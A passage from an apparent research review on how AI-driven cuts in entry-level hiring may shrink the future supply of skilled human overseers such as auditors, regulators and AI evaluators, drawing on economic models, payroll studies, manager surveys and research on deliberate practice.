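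A junior who expects to lose her place with Khan would accept lower pay to keep it, but she may already be working for nothing, and wages in Ide's model cannot fall below zero. She would also pay Khan out of her future salary, but she cannot borrow against it. Khan therefore ignores what the training is worth to her and cuts the post. Ide uses this wage floor to explain how automation can reduce total welfare, measured as the income of present and future generations, even though output rises when firms first adopt it. In practice, a minimum wage would set the floor well above zero.

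Automation can also raise the average. Suppose the software saves Khan enough supervision time that she can run two audits at once. She then hires eight juniors, the other four go to Reid, Moss has none again, and the average for the next generation is 8.67. The average depends on how many juniors work for the best experts, so it can rise even if each audit uses fewer juniors, as long as the best experts do enough additional audits. In the model, new kinds of labour-intensive work can also raise the average, without any saving in supervision. Reading transcripts of AI safety tests could be such work, if leading evaluators hire juniors to do it rather than leave it to software.

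Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, because current tools may save experts too little time or because experts have limited attention. He acknowledges that direct evidence is scarce. Researchers have begun to measure the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but they have not followed the affected workers to their next employers. Some press reports describe graduates taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them.

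Ide's result that skill grows more slowly depends on the assumption that a novice ends up as good as her mentor. Nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI, but Ide cites research on graduates who enter a weak job market or whose placement depends on how much large firms happen to be hiring. This research finds that where graduates first work has lasting effects on their earnings and skills. That makes his mechanism plausible, though a large firm offers many advantages besides its mentors. A junior can also learn from several seniors, or learn what to avoid from a mediocre one.

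Ide's model adds a fourth possible change in AI governance to the three that look alike in discussions of junior work. Few juniors might work for anyone who has overseen a difficult case. A survey could miss this and find as many juniors as before, still doing instructive tasks without AI. To detect it, researchers would have to record who reviews each junior's work as well as where the junior is employed.

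### Practice and the stock of expertise

Ide's experts produce goods and services of any kind. Catalini and colleagues are concerned with people who check what AI produces, and so their model is closest to AI oversight. They treat the ability to do this as a stock that grows through learning and shrinks when people retire, forget or fall behind. With simpler symbols than theirs, the equation is:

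dS/dt = δ × Eᵞ × (W + σP)¹⁻ᵞ − λS

*S* is the stock of human experience in work that is hard to measure, and dS/dt is the rate at which it changes. *E*, *W* and *P* are the time spent on education, routine work and simulated practice. σ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the simulation resembles real work, and γ, also between 0 and 1, is the importance of theory relative to practice. δ is how quickly learning adds to the stock, and λ is how quickly the stock wears away.

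Catalini and colleagues call the resulting trap the "Missing Junior Loop". When AI becomes cheaper than a junior, firms cut the hours that people spend on routine work. Each firm saves money, but *W* falls for everyone. Fewer people gain experience, so *S* begins to shrink just as the economy has more AI output to check. Routine work matters in this account because juniors do it next to experts and see which details the experts look at and which they ignore.

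Because the equation multiplies education by practice, more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose γ is 0.3, so that practice matters more than theory. If routine work halves and nothing replaces it, the stock eventually falls by 38 per cent (0.5 to the power 0.7 is 0.62), and people would need about five times as much education to make up the loss. If γ is 0.7, the stock falls by only 19 per cent, and about a third more education is enough. Catalini and colleagues place entrepreneurship near the practical end and theoretical physics near the theoretical one. They believe γ is well below 1 for many high-stakes tasks, but they do not estimate it for audit or any other oversight work.

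A smaller stock makes each check more expensive. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of having a person verify a task is the wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was good, divided by *S*. If *S* falls by 38 per cent, the cost rises by 62 per cent. Firms then have a stronger reason to let AI do the checking, and Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to hide errors when it does. Because the cost also depends on how long feedback takes, a compliance officer who learns within a week that a loan decision was wrong can check far more cheaply than an evaluator whose safety assessment may not be proved wrong for ten years.

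Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice as a remedy. In the equation, an hour of simulation replaces σ hours of routine work, so if σ is 0.5, a junior who loses ten hours of routine work a week needs twenty hours of simulation to make up for it. They expect AI to generate the exercises, but note that beginners who used to earn while they learned would have to pay to practise. If an employer buys the simulator instead, Becker's problem returns, because the trainee can still leave.

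The equation may make this remedy look easier than it is, because in the model any simulation with σ above zero can replace any amount of real work, given enough hours. In practice, a simulator may teach people about common errors very well but not about rare ones, because its designers didn't know about them, and more hours would not fix that. Trials of simulated practice in other professions can help show how large σ is for different kinds of case.

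The argument depends on the claim that routine work builds the ability to verify. Catalini and colleagues cite payroll evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but this supports only the first step, the fall in *W*. They present no measurements showing that *S* falls afterwards. The equation also does not include age, and it adds an hour of a junior's practice to the stock at once, so it cannot be used to predict whether a shortage would arrive in 2032 or 2045.

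### Juniors who do senior work with AI

Firms may also want more juniors in the long run. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper revised in October 2026, simulates a firm that first cuts junior posts and later relies on juniors more heavily than before. The firm employs juniors and seniors, and its tasks range from those that people can write down to those that depend on tacit knowledge. AI provides a minimum standard of work on the first kind, whoever is using it. As AI improves, it reaches tasks that once needed a senior, and a junior with AI can do them for about a third of the cost.

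In the main scenario, the number of juniors reaches its lowest point in 2027, 19 per cent below its late-2022 level. It then begins to recover, while the number of seniors keeps falling. Juniors' share of the staff rises from 58 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2035. Someone looking only at hiring figures in the 2030s might conclude that the problem had gone away.

In the simulation, juniors' average skill falls from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2035, on a scale where a senior scores 1 and senior work requires at least 0.9. By then they delegate 57 per cent of their work to AI. The firm produces new seniors at 36 per cent of the old rate. Almost all of that decline comes from delegation; if juniors did the same tasks without AI, the figure would be 98 per cent.

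This makes AI output harder to check. The junior can deliver work that meets the standard because the software sets the standard, but when the software makes a plausible mistake, she has to notice it with her own skill, which has declined. Catrinescu's score does not measure how many errors a person catches, but suppose the two fell together, so that a junior who once recognised 73 per cent of wrong decisions now recognised 39 per cent. Under the sampling rule for checking loan decisions, she would have to find no errors in about 770 files, up from about 410, to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent were wrong, though she would probably feel just as confident after 410.

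The firm's managers would see little sign of trouble either. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it has too few seniors for its remaining tacit work. The loss reaches 1.5 per cent of all tasks in 2035 and about 9 per cent in 2050. An ordinary company might accept that loss, but an overseer's most important work may lie in that same small share of tasks, where a case is unfamiliar and the AI is of little help.

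The decline in junior skill comes from one equation, which Catrinescu takes from Caosun and Aral's earlier model of a single worker. In this equation, people learn only from the work they do without AI, and their skill erodes when they delegate. If juniors delegate a share *u* of their work, their average skill settles at (0.2 × (1 − *u*) + 0.02) / 0.3, using the paper's values for learning speed, staff turnover and the skill of new recruits. If *u* is zero this gives 0.73, and if *u* is 0.57 it gives 0.35, close to where the simulation ends in 2050.

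The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI-assisted work teaches nothing. If an hour of it taught half as much as an hour of unassisted work, the formula would give 0.54 instead of 0.35. Experiments on people who learn with AI can test this assumption, at least over short periods.

Catrinescu acknowledges that many of the other numbers are assumptions, including the skill of new recruits, the threshold for senior work and the share of tasks that people had already written down by 2022. No published data measure how quickly AI companies turn tacit work into something their systems can do. The date of the low point in junior hiring follows from the adoption curve Catrinescu imposed, so it isn't an independent forecast. The simulation has also missed one target, because it has firms needing 17 to 31 per cent fewer seniors by mid-2026, while payroll data show senior employment flat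 or rising in the exposed occupations. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms keeping people they no longer strictly need. That may be right, but the simulated fall in senior numbers still deserves less trust than the argument about junior skill.

In the simulation, a firm that gives juniors a fifth of the work that AI cannot do, and makes them do it unaided, produces new seniors at 59 per cent of the old rate instead of 36 per cent. This remedy needs no new technology, but the firm loses about 4 per cent of its output every year. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's output has little reason to agree to it. In an AI audit firm, a second-year auditor might decide on her own whether a developer's evidence supports its safety claim, and some of those decisions would be poor. The firm could protect its clients by having a senior redo each file, but then it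 would pay for the same work twice.

### A hundred recruits a year

A count of people by year of entry is more useful than these models for estimating how many seniors a profession would lose in a particular year, because none of the models gives a simple figure. Suppose a profession hires 100 beginners every year, 5 per cent of its members leave each year, and anyone with 12 to 35 years' experience counts as senior.

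The seniors of 2045 are then the people who joined from 2010 to 2033. After *k* years, 100 × 0.95ᵏ of each year's recruits remain, so 54 are left after 12 years and 17 after 35. Adding up the remaining recruits from the 24 entry years gives about 765 seniors.

Now suppose employers halve their intake in each year from 2026 to 2030. By 2045 those recruits have 15 to 19 years' experience. With normal hiring, 46, 44, 42, 40 and 38 people would remain from the five cohorts, or 210 in total. Halving the intake leaves the profession with 105 fewer seniors, about 14 per cent of the 765 it would otherwise have.

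If employers hire nobody from 2026 to 2033, the profession will have nobody with 12 to 19 years' experience in 2045. With normal hiring, there would have been 364 of them. The profession loses 48 per cent of its seniors, though hiring stops for only eight of the 24 years, because the missing people are the youngest seniors, few of whom would have left by then.

| Year | Seniors missing if intake halves in 2026–2030 | Seniors missing with no intake in 2026–2033 |
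|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0% | 0% |
| 2040 | 10% | 20% |
| 2045 | 14% | 48% |
| 2050 | 11% | 37% |

The number of seniors does not fall until 2038, when the recruits of 2026 would have become senior after twelve years. Beginners hired then could not fill the gap until 2050, so the profession would have to keep older staff for longer, promote people earlier or recruit from other fields.

The calculation assumes that people become senior only after twelve years in the same profession. If five years are enough, the losses in 2045 fall to about 9 and 30 per cent. The losses would be larger in a growing profession, where recent recruits outnumber older ones. If the planned intake grows by 5 per cent a year, halving it leaves 16 per cent fewer seniors in 2045, and stopping it leaves 61 per cent fewer. AI governance is growing, but it also recruits many people in mid-career from other fields, whom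 the calculation leaves out. Nobody appears to have measured how many of its staff leave each year, so the 5 per cent leaving rate is a guess.

To do the same amount of work in 2045, each remaining senior would have to do 16 per cent more if junior hiring were halved and 90 per cent more if it stopped completely. Better software might easily make up the 16 per cent, but 90 per cent would be harder. Agencies that once stopped hiring juniors are the best place to see whether experienced staff managed an increase close to that size.

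## Employment data on whether entry-level roles are disappearing

The size of any shortage of senior auditors and compliance officers in 2045 depends on how much employers cut junior hiring now, and for how long. Economists have looked for such cuts in payroll records, online CVs and job advertisements.

Most of these studies start by measuring an occupation's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that current AI can do or speed up. For one widely used index, researchers had a language model judge which tasks a person could finish in half the time with AI. Economists then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, separately for young and older workers. The older workers serve as a check. If an occupation were shrinking because its clients had less money, employers would probably hire fewer people of every age.

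### The 19 per cent gap in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

After November 2022, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations once had, they now have 89, and they would have 110 if they had kept pace. The headline gap of 19 per cent is how far 89 falls below 110, so much of it is growth that did not happen rather than jobs lost. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it is still widening. Experienced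 workers show nothing comparable, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4 per cent.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their employers since 2022, whereas dismissals would have made them more likely to leave. Reduced hiring hurts the supply of overseers more than dismissals would, because people who are never hired miss the on-the-job correction that even a junior dismissed after two years would have had.

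Still, a 19 per cent cut in beginner hiring is much smaller than the cuts in the earlier example of a profession with a hundred recruits a year. If that profession hired 19 per cent fewer beginners from 2026 to 2030, it would have about 5 per cent fewer seniors in 2045, or about 9 per cent fewer if the cut lasted until 2033. Better software or a few delayed retirements could plausibly make up for either loss.

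Employers may also be hiring some of the missing junior workers later rather than not at all. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the most exposed occupations are only about 5 percentage points behind the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. But many of those workers found their first jobs before the decline began. By 2030, the people who were 22 to 25 in 2026 will have moved into this older group. If the group's gap is still small then, employers will have hired them a few years late, which matters far less for the 2040s than never hiring them.

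### Firms that adopt AI

An exposure score estimates what AI could do in an occupation, but is weak evidence of whether a particular employer uses it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tried to measure actual use more closely by searching American job advertisements for firms recruiting "GenAI integrators" and using CV data to follow those firms' staff (described in Lambert and Schindler, *The Broken Ladder*, 2026). They found that junior employment fell at these firms because hiring slowed, not because of departures or promotions. The result on promotions matters because a firm that had promoted its juniors would have fewer of them but more future seniors.

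This design has weaknesses too, because a firm that recruits someone to build AI into its work may also be reorganising in other ways, and a firm that only buys its staff a chatbot would not count as an adopter.

Klein Teeselink, of King's College London, compared British firms by how exposed their staff were to AI. According to ITPro's *Are we facing an AI-fueled talent pipeline time bomb?*, exposed firms cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average and junior positions by 5.8 per cent. Highly exposed firms also became 16.3 per cent less likely to post new vacancies. Employment fell across the whole firm, though somewhat more steeply for juniors, whereas the decline in the American payrolls was largely confined to the young. Klein Teeselink told ITPro that it was difficult to be certain from the evidence, but that he believed AI had definitely caused part of the reduction.

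### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after American interest rates began to rise, while many companies were still adjusting to the pandemic. The first version of the payroll study drew immediate criticism, and Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by controlling for them in a regression. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed ones, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

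| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Construction is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI, so a rise in rates should have hurt the less exposed occupations more. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. The test isn't conclusive, because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

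Over-hiring is a better explanation of the early part of the decline. Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic, and their lead over other occupations grew by about 13 points by mid-2020. That lead has since fallen by about 30 points, but the first 13 only reversed the boom. By November 2022, exposed occupations were back near their 2018–2019 position, where a simple correction should have stopped. The decline also extends beyond technology. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

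Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because adjusting for it halves the gap. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of any occupation in the least exposed group, so comparing occupations by AI exposure partly means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the lower, adjusted estimate is better. But adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The payroll data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

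Lambert and Schindler make the most serious case for a different cause, remote work. Their data cover 243 million new hires, mostly from online CVs, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, juniors' share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points since 2019. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical order.

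When AI exposure was modeled alone, the junior share of new hires fell by an extra 1.34 points in occupations one standard deviation above average in exposure. The figure for remote work alone was 1.69 points. With both in the same model, the effect of remote work fell only to 1.42 points, while the effect of AI fell to 0.41. The effect of AI shrank similarly in a second version that compared firms instead of regions.

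Remote work could reduce junior hiring because it makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn. Lambert and Schindler cite research by Emanuel and colleagues in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3 per cent more feedback. Lambert and Schindler found that firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later reduced the junior share of their hires by about one percentage point more than similar firms.

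The researchers had a fairly direct measure of remote work but no equivalent data on which firms had adopted AI, so they used an index that estimates what AI might do in each occupation. A poor measure of AI exposure would make AI look less important than it is. Their simulations suggest that random errors in the index would rarely produce their result, but the index could also be systematically wrong, for example by giving high scores to occupations where clients or regulators don't allow AI. In Britain, one of their two designs still shows a significant effect of AI on new hires after adjusting for remote work.

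The payroll researchers repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. The two teams use different data, and one identifies juniors by age while the other uses job titles and work histories. These differences may explain the disagreement, but they do not show who is right.

The best evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment is probably that the decline varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where people have AI do a task outright from those where they use it to learn, revise or check their work. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI did tasks outright, and the effect weakened with age. There was no similar decline where AI mostly assisted people. Neither interest rates nor remote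 work would obviously produce that pattern.

Researchers could better separate the causes of the cut in junior hiring with records of when each firm adopted AI, how much its staff worked from home, and whom it hired. A large employer could run the cleanest test by giving AI to randomly chosen offices and comparing their junior hiring with that of its other offices over several years. The cause affects how long the cut will last. Interest rates can fall within a year, and firms can bring trainees back to the office, but employers are unlikely to give up software that does the work for less.

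### Studies that find little or no effect

Several other 2026 studies, summarised in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), find no clear harm to juniors. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Arntz and colleagues found somewhat lower employment among Germans aged 20 to 29 in AI-exposed occupations, but the difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause.

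Ando and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund, studied job advertisements in 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others, but junior vacancies did not fall significantly more than senior ones. If that pattern is typical, the decline in junior hiring is part of a slowdown at every level in exposed occupations.

These results conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be an auditor but now manages a shop does not raise the unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu examined, even though she did not enter auditing. A moderate effect can also fail to reach statistical significance if the sample is small. However, the German and international findings are reasons to doubt that the American figure applies everywhere.

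The payroll finding may not apply to the whole United States. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, which could be due to chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the typical American firm, so if a large accounting firm turns away a graduate and a small one hires her, the sample may record only the loss. She would still become an auditor but might have a less able mentor, which is the danger in Ide's model.

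### Audit, law, compliance and software testing

The payroll study places accountants, compliance officers, paralegals and information security analysts in the most exposed of its five groups, and lawyers in the second most exposed. Accountants and auditors are also among the occupations where people most often have AI do the task outright. AI governance therefore recruits from several of the occupations where exposure alone would predict the largest fall in junior hiring.

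Comparisons by industry give some support to that expectation. In professional, information and financial services, the payroll data and the government survey agree closely, with gaps of 23 and 21 points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024. These industries include audit firms, law firms and banks' compliance departments. But these employers also have receptionists and office clerks, who are just as exposed as the accountants and may account for much of the decline.

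Employment declined overall in occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, but AI exposure made much less difference there than in occupations with fewer graduates. Most people enter law and audit with a degree, so young people's prospects in these professions may have worsened along with those of other graduates, with AI adding only a little.

Neither of the two large studies gives a figure for trainee auditors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present case studies of software developers, customer service staff and several other occupations, but not of accountants, lawyers, compliance officers or policy analysts. They also release monthly results by occupation, which should make it possible to track accountants and compliance officers separately. But ADP removes employers' names from the data, so they cannot show how many graduates the large accounting firms hire. Lambert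 and Schindler's data do identify employers, and a count of junior hires at the large accounting firms would be a valuable addition to their pooled estimates.

The UK's Institute of Student Employers reported that graduate hiring fell by 8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to ITPro. That figure covers graduate recruitment as a whole, not audit specifically. Even an exact count of graduate hires from one large accounting firm could mislead, because a firm can hire fewer graduates in London while adding school-leavers or moving the same work to an office abroad. Only the total number of people the firm trains would show whether it is producing fewer future seniors.

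Comparing law and audit could also help settle whether remote work or AI is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. Lawyers can easily work from home and are less exposed to AI than most people who can. Bookkeeping and auditing clerks are highly exposed to AI, but the usual classification counts their work as hard to do remotely. Junior hiring should therefore have fallen further among lawyers if remote work is the main cause, and further among the clerks if AI is.

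The evidence for software is more direct, though it covers software jobs in general rather than testing. Klein Teeselink found that job advertisements for software engineers and data analysts were among those that fell most steeply in Britain. Westby and colleagues found that junior software vacancies declined relative to senior ones after ChatGPT appeared. For the junior jobs they still advertised, employers wanted more experience and stronger problem-solving.

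### Government schemes for early careers

Governments train policy analysts and regulators themselves. In education, health and public administration combined, by contrast, the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Part of that comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The payroll sample provides little further evidence, because public administration makes up only 1.5 per cent of it.

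The largest recent change to early-career recruitment in the US government had a political cause. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the end of the Presidential Management Fellows programme as part of an effort to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The programme had brought people with advanced degrees into federal agencies since 1977. Nobody had shown that AI could do the fellows' work, and the programme would have closed even without generative AI.

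In December 2025 the same administration announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about a thousand technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. It is a poor substitute for the fellowship as a source of overseers because it seeks engineers to build and modernise government systems, while the fellowship also took people who wanted to write and apply policy. Two years is also short if judgement takes ten to form, although some recruits may stay in government or take their experience to an audit firm.

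Political decisions of this kind can also mislead researchers. In a study that ranks occupations by AI exposure, a policy analyst job left unfilled because of a presidential order looks the same as one replaced by software. A later president could quickly reopen the fellowship, but the people it would have hired in the meantime would still be missing from the middle ranks in the 2040s.

### What managers say they would do

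Employment figures show what firms did but not why. In an experiment published in November 2026, Rost and Stephany instead asked managers what they would do. They sent a one-page questionnaire to 11,748 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which they define to include services such as tax consultancy. Managers at 1,435 firms replied between June and August 2026.

Each manager imagined that the company needed extra capacity for the long term. Half of the questionnaires, chosen at random, described standardised entry-level tasks, such as maintaining data and doing simple research. The others described entry-level tasks that required professional judgement, such as interpreting information and preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring another junior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

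Managers' average support for using AI was 3.2 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for tasks that required judgement, after adjusting for differences between the firms. They were therefore slightly in favour of using AI for standardised tasks and slightly against it for judgement tasks. They also rated human review of AI output as more important for judgement tasks, but only by 0.15 points, because they already considered it important for standardised ones (4.3 out of 5).

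Their reluctance may not last. Managers whose firms already used more kinds of AI were more willing to choose it over a junior, by about 0.26 points for each additional kind. Two more kinds are associated with a rise in willingness about as large as the fall that judgement produces. This part of the result is only a correlation, and AI enthusiasts may both adopt more of it and give higher ratings. But if using AI does make managers more comfortable with it, judgement will protect junior jobs less as adoption spreads.

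Before reading the scenario, managers also predicted how AI would affect their own hiring over the next two years. Sixty-three per cent expected no effect on entry-level hiring, 31 per cent expected a decrease and 5.5 per cent an increase. For experienced staff, 25 per cent expected a decrease and 10 per cent an increase. Among large firms in the information economy, 43 per cent expected to hire fewer entry-level staff. The question did not measure the size of these changes, so a few firms with big expansion plans could outweigh many small cuts.

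The managers' answers may not match their actual hiring decisions, because the scenario did not mention the junior's salary, the price of the software, the quality of the applicants or any rule requiring a person to do the work. Managers lose nothing by expressing confidence in young people, and may choose differently when they have to cut costs. Firms with falling revenue were more likely to expect AI to reduce their junior hiring (42 per cent, against 28.5 per cent of firms with mixed or steady revenue). The experiment is therefore better evidence of which tasks managers would hand over first than of how many juniors they will hire.

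### Whether the remaining jobs still teach

The tasks that managers say they would hand over to AI first include much of what trainee overseers do now, such as standardised analyses like matching ledger entries to bank statements or rerunning a crashed test. A firm that acted on these answers could keep many of its junior posts but lose the tasks that junior staff learn from.

The study by Westby and colleagues may have found an early sign of this in software, but a job advertisement that asks for problem-solving does not show who will correct the recruit's mistakes. The evidence on remote work has a similar limit. If engineers get less feedback when they sit apart from their teammates, some juniors who have kept their jobs may be learning less than their predecessors did, and employment figures would not show it.

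## Studies of how long professional judgement takes to form

Juniors who get less feedback probably take longer to learn their work, but there is no agreed figure for how long it used to take. The answer depends on whether one measures when a trainee formally qualifies, when her employer first lets her work unsupervised, or how many errors she finds in a test. For example, an auditor might qualify in her third year, run reviews alone from her fifth and still miss most frauds in her fifteenth.

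### Official training periods

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives new reactor inspectors up to 24 months to qualify. Under its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2023), a trainee first studies the NRC, the inspector's role and the technology. Her supervisor can then certify her for limited inspections under detailed supervision. She then takes further technical and interpersonal training and studies one of sixteen specialisms, such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Finally, a board of at least three people questions her for about two hours, mainly on how she would act in realistic situations. If the board recommends her and a senior official agrees, she can inspect independently with routine supervision.

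Nuclear inspectors therefore start working independently when they formally qualify. But the 24 months are a deadline, so they reflect how long the NRC is willing to wait more than how fast people learn. Trainees normally take courses in a fixed order and may spend some of the time waiting for the next one. Managers can also give credit for earlier experience, so a former plant engineer may finish much sooner than a new graduate. The board's decision reflects whether colleagues consider a trainee ready and does not measure how many faults she would find at a plant.

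Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) appears to be faster. The Nuclear Institute's *Help shape the safe future of the UK's nuclear industry*, an advertisement for inspectors who study human error, offers a year of training and mentoring, followed by a full warrant. Every inspector must take a course on effective regulation to get the warrant, according to ONR's training prospectus for 2023–24. The Nuclear Institute's *Latest Vacancies* lists another vacancy, for safeguards work (keeping track of nuclear material), with six to eight months of training.

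These periods are short because the recruits have already learned much of the job elsewhere. The first advertisement asks for a degree and experience in hazardous industries and with safety cases. The second asks for people who have already worked in nuclear accounting or safeguards. *HR director features in Nuclear Institute's journal* (ONR, 2019) describes a much longer route that ONR was planning for beginners. They would spend five years as apprentices, taking a degree and going on secondment to industry, and would then go through a graduate programme and an associate role before becoming inspectors. Someone who started at 18 would be at least 23, and probably several years older, before becoming an inspector.

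Employers recruit for AI governance in the same way when they add it to a privacy lawyer's job. A regulator can train such a person in a year only if a law firm or privacy team has already trained her for several years. If law firms and privacy teams stop hiring juniors, the regulator will have to provide that earlier training itself.

The EU's Audit Directive sets a minimum training period for statutory auditors, whom the law authorises to sign off company accounts. They must pass an examination and complete at least three years of practical training, most of it with an approved auditor or audit firm. A trainee who learns everything in two years still has to complete the third. Audit firms may also have a financial reason to stretch training if, as in Garicano and Rayo's model, they recover its cost from the trainee's work.

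### What predicts an auditor's accuracy

In direct tests, years of experience have been a fairly poor guide to auditors' judgement. Bonner and Lewis (1990), in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, compared auditors' performance on several audit tasks. More experienced auditors did better on average, but specific knowledge and innate ability explained the differences between auditors better than general experience did. Other studies had often failed to find that experience helped at all. Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, suggested that experience improves performance only through the knowledge and skills it produces.

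Suppose one auditor has spent twelve years checking supermarkets' stock, and another has spent four years auditing companies that hid their debts. The second will probably be better at finding hidden debt. A prediction based only on years of experience would favour the first, while one based on a test of what each knows about debt would favour the second. Bonner and Lewis's result is therefore a good reason to stop treating years as a measure of skill. But both auditors learned what they know at work, so the result doesn't suggest that people can become skilled without working on real cases.

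If a person with six well-chosen years of experience can do the work of someone with twelve, an employer could fill part of a cohort gap by giving its younger staff the right cases early. The size of the gap also depends on ability, which employers can't create by training. A profession that hires half as many juniors might lose less than half its future capability if it can identify and hire the most able candidates at 23.

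It may be hard to tell who is developing judgement in the first few years. In *The Role of Tacit Knowledge in Auditor Expertise and Human Capital Development*, Bol, Estep and colleagues (2018) set out to update a 1997 model in which audit firms value tacit knowledge in experienced auditors but not in beginners. If a firm does this, a junior's early appraisals will show little about whether she is learning to notice odd entries.

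### The dispute over deliberate practice

Outside auditing, the largest body of research on how people become experts concerns deliberate practice. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists at a music academy how much they had practised. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the next group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely explain differences in performance.

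Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested that conclusion by combining 88 studies of 11,135 people. They counted as practice any structured activity designed to improve performance. The table shows how much of the variation in performance the amount of practice explained, as first published and as corrected in their *Corrigendum* (2018). At 100 per cent, hours of practice would predict performance exactly.

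| Field | First published | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions comes from only seven results and 321 people, so it is weak evidence that practice does little to train overseers. The people studied were programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, and none were auditors or inspectors. The original correlation was 0.05, and its reported significance implies a plausible range of roughly −0.15 to 0.25. At the top of that range, practice would explain about 6 per cent of the variation in performance.

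A more useful result for AI oversight is that practice explained less of the variation in performance when the task was less predictable. In the original figures, it explained 24 per cent for highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. Deciding whether to suspend an AI system is more like handling an aircraft emergency than like running.

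None of these percentages measures how much a person improves by practising. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) explain in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that practice can improve everybody and still explain none of the difference between them. For example, if all trainee auditors complete the same three years, the amount of training cannot explain why some are better than others, even if none of them could do the job without it.

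Ericsson objected that the 2014 analysis had measured the wrong thing. Ericsson and Harwell's *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019) defines deliberate practice as requiring a qualified teacher who sets an individual goal, a task that gives immediate feedback, and repeated attempts to do better. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only studies that roughly met this standard, practice explained 29 per cent of the variation. The share rose to 61 per cent after they corrected for measurement error. That correction is large partly because they assumed people remember their past practice rather inaccurately.

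Hambrick and colleagues replied that Ericsson's definition had changed over the years, and that he had sometimes let performers design their own practice. In an earlier commentary, Ericsson had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own and some he had previously cited as support. The complaint about his theory is fair, but it does less to weaken the narrower claim that some kinds of practice are more valuable than others, and that claim matters more for training overseers.

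Ericsson and Harwell classify doing one's job as "naïve practice", the least useful kind. By that standard, a junior who matches ledger entries all day gets little useful practice. She gets more when her manager explains why an entry is odd and she tries again on the next file. Even then, the manager chooses files to complete the client's audit, whereas a music teacher chooses pieces for what the student needs to learn.

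A comparison of pianists suggests that some long careers add little skill. Older experts, aged 52 to 68, had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, compared with 17,927 for young experts, yet they played no better on the researchers' tasks. Ericsson and Harwell attribute this to how professionals practise after they leave the academy, which mostly maintains their existing skill. Ageing may also have offset some of what the older pianists gained from the extra practice.

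### Where the ten years come from

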